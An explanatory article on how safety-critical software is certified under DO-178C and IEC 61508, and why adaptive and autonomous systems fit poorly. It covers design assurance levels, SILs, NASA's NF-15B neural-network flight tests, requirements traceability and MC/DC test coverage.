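# Certifying autonomous systems under standards written for deterministic software

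## How safety-critical software and its human operators are certified

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product, organisation or person meets the applicable rules. An airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, and so do its pilots. The two main standards for software whose failure could kill people are DO-178C, for software on board aircraft, and IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in industry. Both developed around programs whose behaviour engineers could specify fully in advance, with a trained person available to handle whatever the engineers had missed. Autonomous systems, which make decisions and act on them without human supervision or control, do not fit this arrangement well. Authorities inspect equipment and examine the people who operate it, but an uncrewed aircraft that chooses its own route around a storm is equipment doing a pilot's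 job.

People were certified before machines were. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) traces the practice to the European craft guilds of the 12th century, where membership was evidence of a craftsman's skill. Machines needed certification once they took over part of the skilled work. Fisher and colleagues also distinguish three terms that people often confuse. A regulation is a rule, policy or law that a recognised authority sets out to ensure safe design and operation. A standard is a document, usually written by an expert panel, that gives guidance on proving compliance. Certification is an independent body's check that a system complies with the regulations, and they describe it as a legal rather than a scientific assessment.

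### Rules, means of compliance and evidence

Airworthiness regulations contain little about software itself. They limit how often dangerous failures may occur and leave it to the manufacturer to show that its code meets the limit. Authorities therefore announce a means of compliance, a method they will accept for showing that a rule is met. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), from the European aviation safety agency (EASA), recognises DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means". A manufacturer may propose another method, but must then persuade the agency, for each product, that it gives an equivalent level of software safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes the same position in the United States. Its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) is neither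 mandatory nor a regulation, though anyone who uses the method it describes must follow it in all applicable respects. Almost everyone uses that method, but the option to propose another matters for unusual software because it allows a new method of approval to be introduced without changing the law.

RTCA, a US standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote DO-178C, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. The standard sets objectives for each process in the software's life, lists activities that would satisfy them, and describes the evidence that shows they have been met. The processes include planning, development, verification, configuration management, and quality assurance. Developers first write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from directly. They also record which code and tests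 correspond to each requirement (traceability) and measure how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised (structural coverage).

The applicant submits only some of the project's records to the authority. At the start, it submits a plan for how the project will meet each objective. At the end, it submits a summary of what the project did and an index of the exact software configuration. Everything else, from test results to problem reports, must be available on request. Reviewers therefore judge mainly from records and do not repeat the testing.

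Certification authorities approve one particular version of the software. When a manufacturer wants to modify software approved under an earlier edition of the standard, EASA expects a change impact analysis, in which the manufacturer works out what the change affects, decides which checks to repeat, and runs them. This procedure depends on a person making the change on the ground and knowing when it happened.

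### From failure severity to a design assurance level

How many objectives apply depends on the harm a failure could do. The manufacturer's safety assessment takes each function of the aircraft, asks what would follow if it failed or misbehaved, and puts the answer in one of five classes. The class limits how often the failure may occur. It also fixes the design assurance level (DAL) of any software that could cause the failure. (DO-178C's own term is "software level".)

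| Class of failure | Typical worst effect | Average probability per flight hour | DAL | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, some serious or fatal injuries | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, much heavier crew workload | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
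| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | may exceed 10⁻⁵ | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | no limit | E | 0 |

Level A adds only two objectives to those of Level B, but one of them requires the strictest coverage measure in the standard. Level A also requires someone other than the developer to verify 30 of its objectives, compared with 18 at Level B.

US law expresses the probabilities in words. Under the FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), an extremely improbable failure is one that is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. The European terms, as summarised by the training firm Sofema Aviation (2024), set an average probability of the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would have an expected 0.09 such failures over its 90 million flight hours.

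Regulators derived the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each potentially catastrophic failure condition from accident records. The records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and aircraft systems accounted for roughly a tenth of these. Regulators therefore set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided this limit equally among them.

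### From risk reduction to a safety integrity level

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), grades a safety function by how much it must reduce risk. For example, a chemical tank could burst if its ordinary control system lets the pressure climb, so engineers add a separate safety function made up of a sensor, a programmable controller and a valve that shuts off the inflow. They estimate how often the tank would get into danger without this function and how often a burst would be acceptable to the owner or under the law. The gap between the two figures is the risk reduction the function must provide, and its size determines a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4.

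*Functional Safety*, a course text by Mary Ann Lundteigen (2026), gives the example of a safety function that may fail no more than once in every 200 times the plant needs it. This is a probability of failure on demand of 5 × 10⁻³, which falls within SIL 2. If the dangerous situation arises once a year, the accident should happen once in 200 years on average, so the function reduces the risk by a factor of 200.

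The standard sets a probability of failure on demand for functions that the plant needs less than once a year, and a rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions that work more often or continuously.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Probability of failure on demand (rare use) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
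| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

Some industries rule out SIL 4 because they think systems that reliable are unrealistic to build and run, but railway signalling depends on it because it has few other ways to reduce risk. The certifier is often different too. A maker of controllers or sensors usually gets its SIL certificate from an independent company, such as one of the German TÜV firms, and the plant owner uses that certificate to help show the national authority that the whole installation complies.

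DALs and SILs cannot be converted into each other, because a DAL depends on how severe the consequences of a failure could be, while a SIL depends on how much risk one safety function must remove beyond what the other protections already remove. A severe hazard with several independent protections may therefore need only a modest SIL from each.

### Why software has no failure rate of its own

The hourly figures in both tables apply to an aircraft function or a safety function as a whole. Engineers can divide such a figure among pumps, valves and circuit boards because these wear out or break at random, and long records show how often. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in the requirements or the code is present in every copy from the first day, and any copy that receives the inputs that trigger it will fail. These faults are called systematic, and Lundteigen notes that reliability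 calculations cannot always account for them. She recalls that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many safety engineers cited hidden software faults as one reason for staying with hard-wired relays.

Running a program under realistic conditions and counting its failures can support a claim of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, but is impractical for a claim of 10⁻⁹. If the program fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance that it survives t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95 per cent confident that λ is below 10⁻⁹, a tester needs about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A hundred copies running side by side would still take 3,400 years, and any change to the program would mean starting the test again. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, the lenient end of SIL 1, the same calculation gives 34 years for one copy or about four months for a hundred.

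The standards grade the effort that goes into development. A higher SIL brings stricter demands on hardware architecture, working procedures, support tools and programming techniques, while a higher DAL brings more objectives and more independent checking. DO-178C states that developing software to a given level does not give it a failure rate, and that a safety assessment may not use the level as one. Meeting the 71 objectives at Level A therefore does not demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The objectives reflect the engineering profession's judgement of how much care is enough when the consequences of failure are catastrophic, based on experience with familiar kinds of software.

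### Editions of the standards up to late 2026

The first DO-178 dates from 1981, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. DO-178B followed in December 1992, and DO-178C in December 2011 added supplements on model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical techniques for showing that a property holds in all modelled cases). According to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), the committee behind DO-178C thought DO-178B had struck the right balance between effort and confidence, and revised it "without raising the bar". Companies with a sound record under DO-178B may, on certain conditions, keep using their established processes for new software.

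IEC 61508 first appeared in 1998. The second edition of its software part came out on 30 April 2010, as IEC (2010) records.

Both DO-178C and the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 are still current in late 2026. A June status report by the FAA (2026) lists a new advisory circular and a supplement to DO-178C on off-the-shelf and open-source software, but no new edition of DO-178 itself. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication in early 2027. IEC (2026) describes the new general part as clarifying the standard's scope on artificial intelligence and referring to outside guidance, but does not announce a set of requirements for learning software.

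### How a pilot earns approval

Regulators certify human pilots differently from software. In the United States, an applicant for a private pilot certificate must be at least 17, pass a medical examination and log at least 40 hours of flight time, some with an instructor and some alone. The applicant must then pass a written knowledge test, followed by a practical test in which an examiner asks questions and observes a flight. Airline captains need a higher certificate, which normally requires a minimum age of 23 and 1,500 hours of flight time. Pilots must also renew their approval. Private pilots fly a review with an instructor every two years, and under the traditional airline rules a captain takes a proficiency check every twelve months, with another check or a simulator course in between.

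Pilots, unlike software, have no specification. An examiner watches a candidate fly for perhaps two hours, with a few simulated emergencies, and infers from this small sample that the candidate will cope with thousands of situations that no test included. This inference relies on qualities that examiners never test, such as common sense, the wish to stay alive, and the tendency of people who handle one engine failure well to handle the next one well. In an emergency that needs immediate action, US flight rules let the pilot in command depart from any of those rules as far as the emergency requires. Under DO-178C, by contrast, software behaviour that no requirement calls for counts as a defect.

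The aircraft's certification assumes that there is a pilot. *AC 25.1309-1A*, an older FAA circular on the airworthiness rules, describes a requirement for system monitoring, failure warnings and the capability for "appropriate corrective crew action". The severity classes also assume a crew, since a failure can count as major because it gives the crew extra work that they are expected to manage. An autopilot that disconnects in cruise and sounds a warning is a nuisance when two pilots are in their seats, but the same disconnection could lose the aircraft if nobody is on board and no one on the ground can take over in time. The same code could then need a much higher DAL.

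### Automated, adaptive and autonomous systems

An automated system, such as an autopilot that holds an altitude, carries out a task in steps its designers fixed, while a person remains responsible for the result. An autonomous system makes the decisions itself. Fisher and colleagues use a scale from no autonomy to full autonomy, based largely on what the human may stop doing. Under partial autonomy, the operator must watch constantly and be ready to step in at once. Under conditional autonomy, the operator may look away but must respond when the system signals that it needs help. Under high autonomy, the operator may leave the system alone within set circumstances, such as inside a certain area. Fisher and colleagues also distinguish the level of autonomy from its scope. A vacuum cleaner that only finds its way round a room has less scope than one that also chooses when to clean, although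 neither needs help.

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, defines an adaptive system as one whose behaviour changes through an active feedback process when the system or its environment changes. This includes a controller that measures how the aircraft responds and adjusts its own parameters, but not one that looks up its settings in a table according to airspeed and temperature, because engineers worked out every entry in advance. An adaptive controller may make no decision that a pilot would recognise as one, so a system can be adaptive without being autonomous. A system can also be autonomous without being adaptive, as when a program chooses a diversion airport on its own by rules that never change.

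For certification, the most useful way to classify software is by when its behaviour becomes fixed. Programmers fix the behaviour of a rule-based or planning agent when they write the code. The agent may weigh goals, beliefs about the world and possible plans, and it may face an enormous number of situations, but a reviewer can read its rules. Much of the early work on certifying autonomous aircraft concerned agents of this kind.

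A trained and frozen system gets its behaviour from data. Developers adjust the parameters of, say, a neural network until its outputs match a set of examples, then switch off learning before the product enters service. The version that flies is therefore the one the testers examined, which is an important assumption of the standards. But Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a network's structure bears little or no resemblance to the process it imitates, so a reviewer cannot trace the finished algorithm to an understanding of that process. The training data must fully contain the intended behaviour, because nobody has written it down anywhere else.

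Software that adapts in service keeps changing after approval, either continuously or at intervals. Its behaviour depends on its learned state, which is the set of parameter values it has reached through its operating history. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that only someone who knows that history can predict the software's performance. Two aircraft could leave the factory with identical software and respond differently to the same gust a year later. Whether such software counts as "deterministic" is disputed. When Wilkinson and colleagues reported in 2016, industrial plants and missiles already used adaptive systems, but civil aircraft did not.

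## Adaptive flight control and the assumption of complete specification

Flight control was the first serious test of how well the standards work for software that keeps changing. Engineers have worked on adaptive flight controllers since at least the 1960s, largely because such a controller might keep a damaged aircraft flyable. The basic equations are short enough to show exactly where the usual approach to certification fails.

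### How a controller comes to adjust itself

A flight controller compares what the pilot asked for with what the sensors measure, then moves the control surfaces to close the gap. Suppose the pilot wants a roll rate of 20 degrees per second and the aircraft is rolling at 15. The error e is 5, and a common type of fixed controller turns it into a surface command u by adding three terms:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

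The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error that has built up, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the multipliers Kp, Ki and Kd, called gains, during design. They use a mathematical model of the aircraft at one speed and altitude, and the gains then stay fixed. If the real aircraft differs from the model, control gets worse, so engineers leave a margin for the difference.

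One set of gains rarely suits a whole flight. The force from a control surface grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so a gain that works well on approach is about four times too strong at twice the speed. A gain-scheduled controller stores a table of gains and selects from it using the Mach number and other measurements. Wilkinson and colleagues left gain scheduling out of their detailed analysis for the FAA because the ordinary methods of DO-178C can already verify a few predetermined states.

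The table has no row for damage that nobody foresaw. If one side of the tail jams, the Mach number stays the same, and the controller goes on using the gains for an intact aircraft. A model-reference adaptive controller has a way to respond. It contains a reference model, which is a short calculation of how a healthy aircraft would answer the stick. For roll on NASA's F-15 research aircraft, according to Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, this was a simple lag. After a stick movement the ideal roll rate climbs smoothly towards a value proportional to that movement, and covers about 63 per cent of the distance in a set time. The controller then repeats a loop:

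1. It calculates the response that the reference model would give to the pilot's command.
2. It subtracts the measured response, which leaves the error e.
3. It changes one or more internal parameters in the direction that should reduce e.
4. It uses the new parameters in its next command to the control surfaces.

In the simplest version there is one adjustable weight W. The controller multiplies it by some signal x, such as the pilot's roll command, and adds the product W·x to its output. The weight follows the rule

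dW/dt = G·e·x

where the adaptation gain G sets how fast the controller learns. With G = 0.5, x = 2 and an error of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 per second. If the error persisted for three seconds, a weight that started at zero would reach 0.3 and the controller would be adding 0.6 to its command. In practice the error shrinks as the correction grows, and the weight levels off.

Choosing G is difficult. If it is too low, a damaged aircraft may be lost before the controller adjusts. Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, points out that if it is too high, the system loses its tolerance for delays between command and response. Nguyen also describes parameter drift, in which a small but lasting disturbance makes a weight grow without limit even though the surface commands stay within bounds. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced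 Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, notes that once the aircraft is flying well, the remaining errors are much smaller than the sensor noise, so a controller that keeps learning will learn from the noise.

Designers have partial answers. NASA's F-15 used a rule that Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, set out in full. In the notation above it is

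dW/dt = G·(e·x − L·|e|·W)

The extra term pulls the weight back towards zero, more strongly as the weight grows. For a steady signal x, a weight that starts at zero cannot grow beyond x/L in size. The F-15 rule also replaced the plain error with a weighted sum of the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. A Lyapunov proof, which tracks an energy-like quantity and shows that it cannot keep growing, guaranteed that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded. But Nguyen observes that standard Lyapunov theory provides no measure of how close a system is to instability, which designers of conventional controllers routinely calculate. Wilkinson and colleagues are more hopeful about a newer method, L1 adaptive control, which lets designers set the learning speed separately from the controller's robustness.

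### Why "deterministic" is the wrong test

Engineers often use "deterministic" to distinguish ordinary software from software that adapts. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and initial state. The rules above meet that definition because they contain no random term, so two controllers that both start with W at 0.3 and receive identical measurements will issue identical commands. Jacklin likewise describes most adaptive controllers as deterministic and attributes the non-determinism to the environment they learn from.

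Nguyen uses the word differently, to describe whether anyone can predict what an adaptive system will do. Nguyen therefore counts atmospheric turbulence and process noise (random disturbances in the controlled system) as causes of unpredictability, along with neural networks that start from random weights. Conventional software can also fail the strict definition. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a multithreaded program, in which several strands of calculation share memory and may access it in a different order on each run. Designers can manage this, for instance by ensuring that every calculation finishes before its deadline.

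Wilkinson and colleagues set out to define "deterministic" as one of their basic terms. They found that an adaptive system's output may be deterministic or nondeterministic depending on where and how the system uses feedback, and they dropped both words from the rest of their report. Instead, they asked how well engineers can understand, predict and verify the effect of the adaptation.

The definition assumes "the same initial state", which a tester can usually restore in a fixed program by restarting it. In an adaptive controller, that state includes what the controller has learned, here the weights. A test needs a starting state, an input and an expected output. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the expected output is hard to establish because the exact state has evolved through learning and cannot be observed.

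A tester with the right access can read an adaptive controller's learned state once it exists, so "unobservable" is too strong as a general claim. On the F-15, NASA displayed the network's weights in the control room and recorded them on board. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes later held the weights at the values recorded at the end of a task. This made the adaptive controller a fixed one, which they could analyse with standard methods. But nobody can say at the time of approval which states a fleet will reach after years of service or after unforeseen damage.

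### What engineers cannot settle before operation

The standards assume that, before a system enters service, engineers can specify its correct behaviour, predict what it will do and verify that the two agree. Adaptive control weakens each part of this assumption.

Specification is easiest in normal flight, because the reference model defines the response that the designers want. After damage, the aircraft may no longer be able to produce that response, and someone has to decide how much worse a response is acceptable. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes faced this problem with a jammed tail surface, which makes a pitch command also roll the aircraft. They found no well-established criteria for how far a controller should reduce such coupling, so they could only compare its size with and without adaptation. That comparison can show an improvement, but a certifier needs a limit to check the coupling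 against.

It is hard to predict what an adaptive controller will learn. The controller may settle on weights that are better than similar ones but much worse than the best set, or it may take too long to settle. Jacklin reported in 2006 that no analytical or formal method could guarantee that a controller would learn the best values within a given time, and Nguyen described the same gap in 2018.

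Testing cannot verify an adaptive flight controller of this kind because its weights can take too many combinations of values. The three neural networks on the F-15, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, had 23 weights in total. If each weight could take only ten values, there would be 10²³ combinations, and a computer checking a million per second would need about three billion years. Real weights vary continuously, so Wilkinson and colleagues describe the set of possible values as infinite even when designers limit the range.

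Wilkinson and colleagues thought adaptive controllers could be certified within the existing regulatory framework, although some of the necessary analysis tools did not yet exist. Their example was a flight controller that calculates new parameters continuously but uses them only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a detected failure. They proposed to confine each parameter to a range in which the controller is provably stable, and to require the control error to shrink to nearly zero. Engineers would verify those properties mainly by analysis, because testing could not cover all the learned states. DO-178C treats the requirements from the wider system design as correct and complete, so on this view the main problem is writing good enough requirements before software development starts.

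The proposal is reasonable for a controller with a few parameters and a good mathematical model, but less convincing for severe damage, where the model behind the proof may no longer describe the aircraft. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that when a controller recalculates its own control settings directly, designers may be unable to set safe bounds or provide a backup. *Safe AI* (2022) raises a broader doubt about learning systems in general, saying it is unclear whether standards that require complete specification beforehand can apply to software that keeps adapting in the field.

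### Hazards that are missing from the list

Safety assessment makes a similar assumption, which Fisher and colleagues break into three parts: the set of possible hazards is finite, engineers can identify all of them beforehand, and the set will not change during the system's life. If all three hold, engineers can protect against each hazard in turn.

Complex surroundings undermine the first two parts whether or not the software learns. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the difficulty as a heavy-tailed distribution, in which many very rare hazards together account for a large share of the risk. If there were 10,000 hazards, each occurring once in 100 million hours, one of them would occur every 10,000 hours on average. A 10,000-hour test programme would therefore be likely to reveal only about one, and fixing it would remove a ten-thousandth of the risk. The paper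 concerns road vehicles, whose surroundings are more crowded than an airliner's, and concludes that developers must plan for gaps in the requirements after deployment.

Learning in service undermines the third part. Fisher and colleagues point out that with online learning, engineers are unsure of the system's own behaviour as well as its environment, because the system may have learned something new. Adaptive flight controllers also raise a further problem. They are attractive mainly because they might cope with damage missing from the hazard list, but a safety assessment based on that list cannot account for this benefit.

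### NASA's F-15 flights

NASA flight-tested the idea in its Intelligent Flight Control System project. FlightGlobal reported that earlier trials used a neural network "pre-trained" on the F-15's aerodynamic data. In 2006 the project flew a second-generation system that learned during flight. According to *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009), one of its aims was to gain experience that would help engineers develop ways to verify flight-critical neural networks.

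The aircraft was a heavily modified F-15B with two extra control surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wing. Its basic controller used a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate which surface movements would produce the response the pilot wanted, and a three-term controller like the one described earlier corrected the remaining error. The neural networks added a further correction. They updated their weights 80 times a second and needed no information about what had failed. To stop the networks from adapting to trivial errors, engineers let them learn only when errors exceeded 120 per cent of those seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres.

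The networks ran on a separate research computer with three 400 MHz processor boards, two for the experiment and one for communication with the aircraft. The F-15's main flight control system had four redundant channels, but the research computer had no duplicate. Larson and colleagues explain that this simplified the hardware and software but added risk.

*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues) describes two kinds of simulated failure. In one, the flight computer froze the left stabilator, half of the all-moving horizontal tail, either at its trimmed position or a few degrees away from it. With a four-degree offset, the right stabilator had to deflect three degrees further to keep the nose level, and each aileron moved by more than five degrees to stop the aircraft from rolling. The other failure changed how the canards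 responded to the angle of the airflow, which made the aircraft less stable because its pitch stability depended on that response.

The team aimed to show that adaptation could improve the aircraft's handling by one level on test pilots' standard scale. The cockpit options allowed about 450 configurations, and the team tested a small subset of them. The team dropped supersonic flight because of design difficulties and limited resources, and kept to altitudes between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and speeds below Mach 0.95.

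### Guarding against a wrong command

The engineers most feared a hardover, in which the research computer suddenly drives a control surface a long way in one direction and holds it there. The first protection was a set of flight limits with two settings. In the narrower setting, the system returned to the conventional controller if the angle of attack left the range from −4 to 12 degrees, the bank angle passed 90 degrees, or the normal acceleration left the range from −1 to 2.1 g. The wider setting allowed up to 5 g.

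In simulation, the monitor using these limits triggered too late or not at all. In one case, a pitch-up hardover triggered disengagement at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll case, the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the monitor never triggered. The pilots had asked for changes of no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways when the system disengaged.

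The team therefore added what it called a floating limiter. It placed a moving window around each neural network command. Within the window the command could change as fast as the actuators allowed, while the window itself moved much more slowly. A command that kept going in one direction soon reached the edge, where the limiter slowed it down and told the network to stop learning. If the command stayed at the edge for a set time, 0.1 seconds in pitch and 0.25 seconds in roll and yaw, the conventional controller took over. The results that Larson and colleagues report from simulation are striking:

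| Simulated hardover | Peak acceleration without floating limiter | Peak with floating limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch-up command | about 10.5 g | about 2.3 g |
| With canard failure | 11 g | about 2.5 g |
| With left stabilator locked at trim | 8.5 g | about 2.5 g |

In the canard case, the predicted load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200 per cent of the design limit without the limiter and stayed well below 80 per cent with it. To look for moments when a hardover would be harmful, the team inserted one at every half-second of a simulated manoeuvre, which meant 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre.

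Engineers had to set the limiter's drift rates separately for each axis and for the type and size of the failure, a weakness that matters more for certification than for research. The limiter made the neural networks safe to fly, but it required advance knowledge of the failure that the networks themselves did not need. In a few simulations of the largest failures, it also disengaged the networks almost at once, when they had the most to correct. The team dealt with those cases by rerunning them with recorded inputs from human pilots.

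### What happened in the air

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that, with the stabilator frozen and no adaptation, moving the stick forward or back produced more roll than pitch. They described the results of engaging the neural networks as mixed. The pitch response generally improved, but the pilots also encountered a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's responses and so sustain the oscillation. NASA's follow-on researchers later judged that adaptation had brought little or no improvement for failed control surfaces, and flew an improved controller that performed significantly better.

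The oscillation is revealing because the simulation was otherwise good. When Larson and colleagues fed it the pilot's recorded stick movements, the simulated aircraft matched the real one very closely, apart from a small signal in yaw. But a recording fixes what the pilot does, so it cannot show how a pilot will react to a controller that is itself changing in response to the pilot. Nguyen cites the F-15 oscillations as an example of how people and adaptive systems can interact unpredictably.

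The original design used the same model-based method in all three axes. During development, a failure on one side of the aircraft unexpectedly caused strong, unwanted coupling between the axes, which the neural networks did not reduce. According to Bomben and colleagues, the team had to replace the yaw part with a more traditional controller before the handling became acceptable. Some of the success therefore came from engineers redesigning the controller after they had seen the failure, which is not an option once an aircraft is in service.

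The tests with reduced stability went better. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth found that adaptation improved the aircraft's stability margins, but also that continued manoeuvring kept changing the adaptation. There may therefore be no final set of weights on which to base an approval. NASA also tried a tool that estimated the network's performance from the variation in its weights. Jacklin reports high confidence and small control errors in one test with a two-degree stabilator failure. The tool does not compare the weights with correct values, so a good reading shows only that learning has become steady, possibly on the wrong values.

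### Research flights and civil approval

The F-15 needed no civil certificate for these flights. Under US law, an aircraft that a government agency operates for a governmental function, including aeronautical research, can fly as a public aircraft without a civil airworthiness certificate. The agency itself decides whether the aircraft is fit to fly. A conference version of the paper by Larson and colleagues describes the F-15 as "certified for flight test", but this refers to approval for a research programme, which is much narrower than approval to carry passengers.

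NASA's own checks were still thorough. Engineers wrote a test procedure for each requirement, and both a test conductor and a witness judged whether the software passed. They left some minor faults in place and gave the crew procedures to work around them. These tests could establish that the code did what its designers intended, but they could not cover every state the networks might learn, so NASA also relied on a conventional controller that could take over, enough altitude to recover, trained test pilots, and engineers on the ground monitoring the networks' weights. Before each change of experimental settings, the control room cleared the selection and then confirmed it from the aircraft's instruments, and an airline could not take all these precautions on every flight.

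Military users have taken adaptive control further. Wilkinson and colleagues list Boeing's production of a guided bomb (the Joint Direct Attack Munition) and a demonstration on a small uncrewed model of the F/A-18 fighter. Neither is a precedent for approving an airliner.

Nguyen stated in January 2018 that no adaptive flight control software had been certified for use in commercial airspace. That is the latest clear statement on the subject, but an authority may have approved such a controller since. Nguyen also noted that DO-178C does not address adaptive flight control. The standard has had no new edition since then, so any later applicant would have faced much the same problem.

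## Tracing requirements and measuring test coverage under DO-178C

DO-178C relies mainly on comparison. At each stage from requirements to finished program, reviewers check for anything missing or added. In the conference talk *DO-178C*, Cofer (2012) describes the goal as software that implements its requirements and nothing else. It is especially hard to show that adaptive and autonomous software implements nothing beyond its requirements.

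### One requirement, from aircraft to machine code

A simplified warning horn for the landing gear shows how the stages connect.

| Stage | Example | What the checks should catch |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | The aircraft warns the crew if it is near the ground with its landing gear up. | Mistakes at this stage are for the wider system design to find |
| High-level requirement | The horn sounds within half a second if the height is below 500 feet and the gear is not locked down, or if the crew presses a test button. | System requirements that the software team overlooked, and functions nobody asked for |
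| Low-level requirements | Read the height 20 times a second. Treat the aircraft as low after three readings in a row below 500 feet. | Details that contradict the high-level requirement or add to it |
| Source code | One "if" statement with three conditions | Code without a requirement, arithmetic overflow, variables used before they have a value, calculations that take too long |
| Object code | The machine instructions that the compiler produces | Functions that the compiler added, and mismatches with the processor |
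| Tests | Set the height to 400 feet with the gear up, and expect the horn | Wrong behaviour with normal inputs or abnormal ones, such as a failed height sensor |
| Coverage report | A record of the code that ran during the tests | Missing tests, missing requirements and code that never runs |

Software engineers added the rule about three readings in a row so that a single false reading would not set off the horn. Because the rule does not come from the system requirement, DO-178C calls it a derived requirement. The rule delays the warning slightly and could suppress it altogether if the height sensor is erratic. The software team must therefore justify the rule and report it to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment, who would not otherwise know about it.

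Traceability links run in both directions. A reviewer should be able to follow a system requirement down to code and a test, and a gap means that nobody has implemented or tested part of the requirement. The reviewer should also be able to trace every line of code back up to a requirement. Suppose a programmer has left in a line that silences the horn when a maintenance switch is on. The line may work perfectly, but the reviewer finds no requirement for it, so the team must either remove it or justify it.

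If the reviewer misses that line, the team can still find it by measuring structural coverage. Testers write tests from the requirements while a tool records which parts of the code run. No requirement mentions the maintenance switch, so no test turns it on, and the tool reports that the silencing line never ran. The team then has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, the code has no purpose, or someone deliberately disabled it for this aircraft. Wilkinson and colleagues list several purposes of measuring coverage, including exposing unintended functions and checking that the requirements are as detailed as the code.

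### Three conditions and four tests

The coverage measure becomes stricter as the design assurance level rises. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

In the horn example, let A mean "the aircraft is low", B "the gear is not locked down" and C "the crew is pressing the test button". The horn sounds if (A and B) or C. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

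| Test | A | B | C | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | sounds |
| 2 | false | true | false | silent |
| 3 | true | false | false | silent |
| 4 | true | false | true | sounds |

Only A changes between tests 1 and 2, and the outcome changes with it. The same is true of B between tests 1 and 3, and of C between tests 3 and 4. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so ten conditions could need as few as 11 tests out of 1,024 possible combinations.

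The extra tests catch mistakes that Level B testing can miss. Suppose the programmer typed "or" in place of "and", so that the code reads (A or B) or C. A tester could satisfy the Level B measure with two tests, one with A and B true and C false, the other with all three false, and the faulty program would pass both. Test 2 exposes the mistake because the faulty program sounds the horn in normal cruise, when the gear is up and the aircraft is high.

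But even with only three conditions, full MC/DC does not prove that the code is correct, because it depends on the quality of the requirements-based tests behind it. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes A and (B or C), the program still passes all four tests above, and they still achieve full MC/DC. The test button now works only below 500 feet. Test 4 misses this fault because it corresponds to a parked aircraft, where a tester would naturally try the button. Pressing it in a simulated cruise would reveal the fault, and a careful reading of the requirement should suggest that test.

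### States that code coverage does not count

In the simplest adaptive controller, one line of code updates a weight by adding the product of the adaptation gain, the error, the signal and the time step. The line contains no decision, so one test that runs it gives full coverage under all three measures. Coverage is the same whether the weight was 0.3 or 30 during the test, although the aircraft might respond well with one value and badly with the other.

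Testers normally handle large ranges of values by dividing them into equivalence classes, groups of inputs that the program should treat alike. Every height below 500 feet should have the same effect on the horn, so testers need to try only a few values, including some just above and below the limit. If engineers divided each of ten learned parameters into ten ranges, they would have 10¹⁰ classes. Running one 20-second manoeuvre in each class would take more than 6,000 years. A million randomly chosen runs could reach at most 0.01 per cent of the classes.

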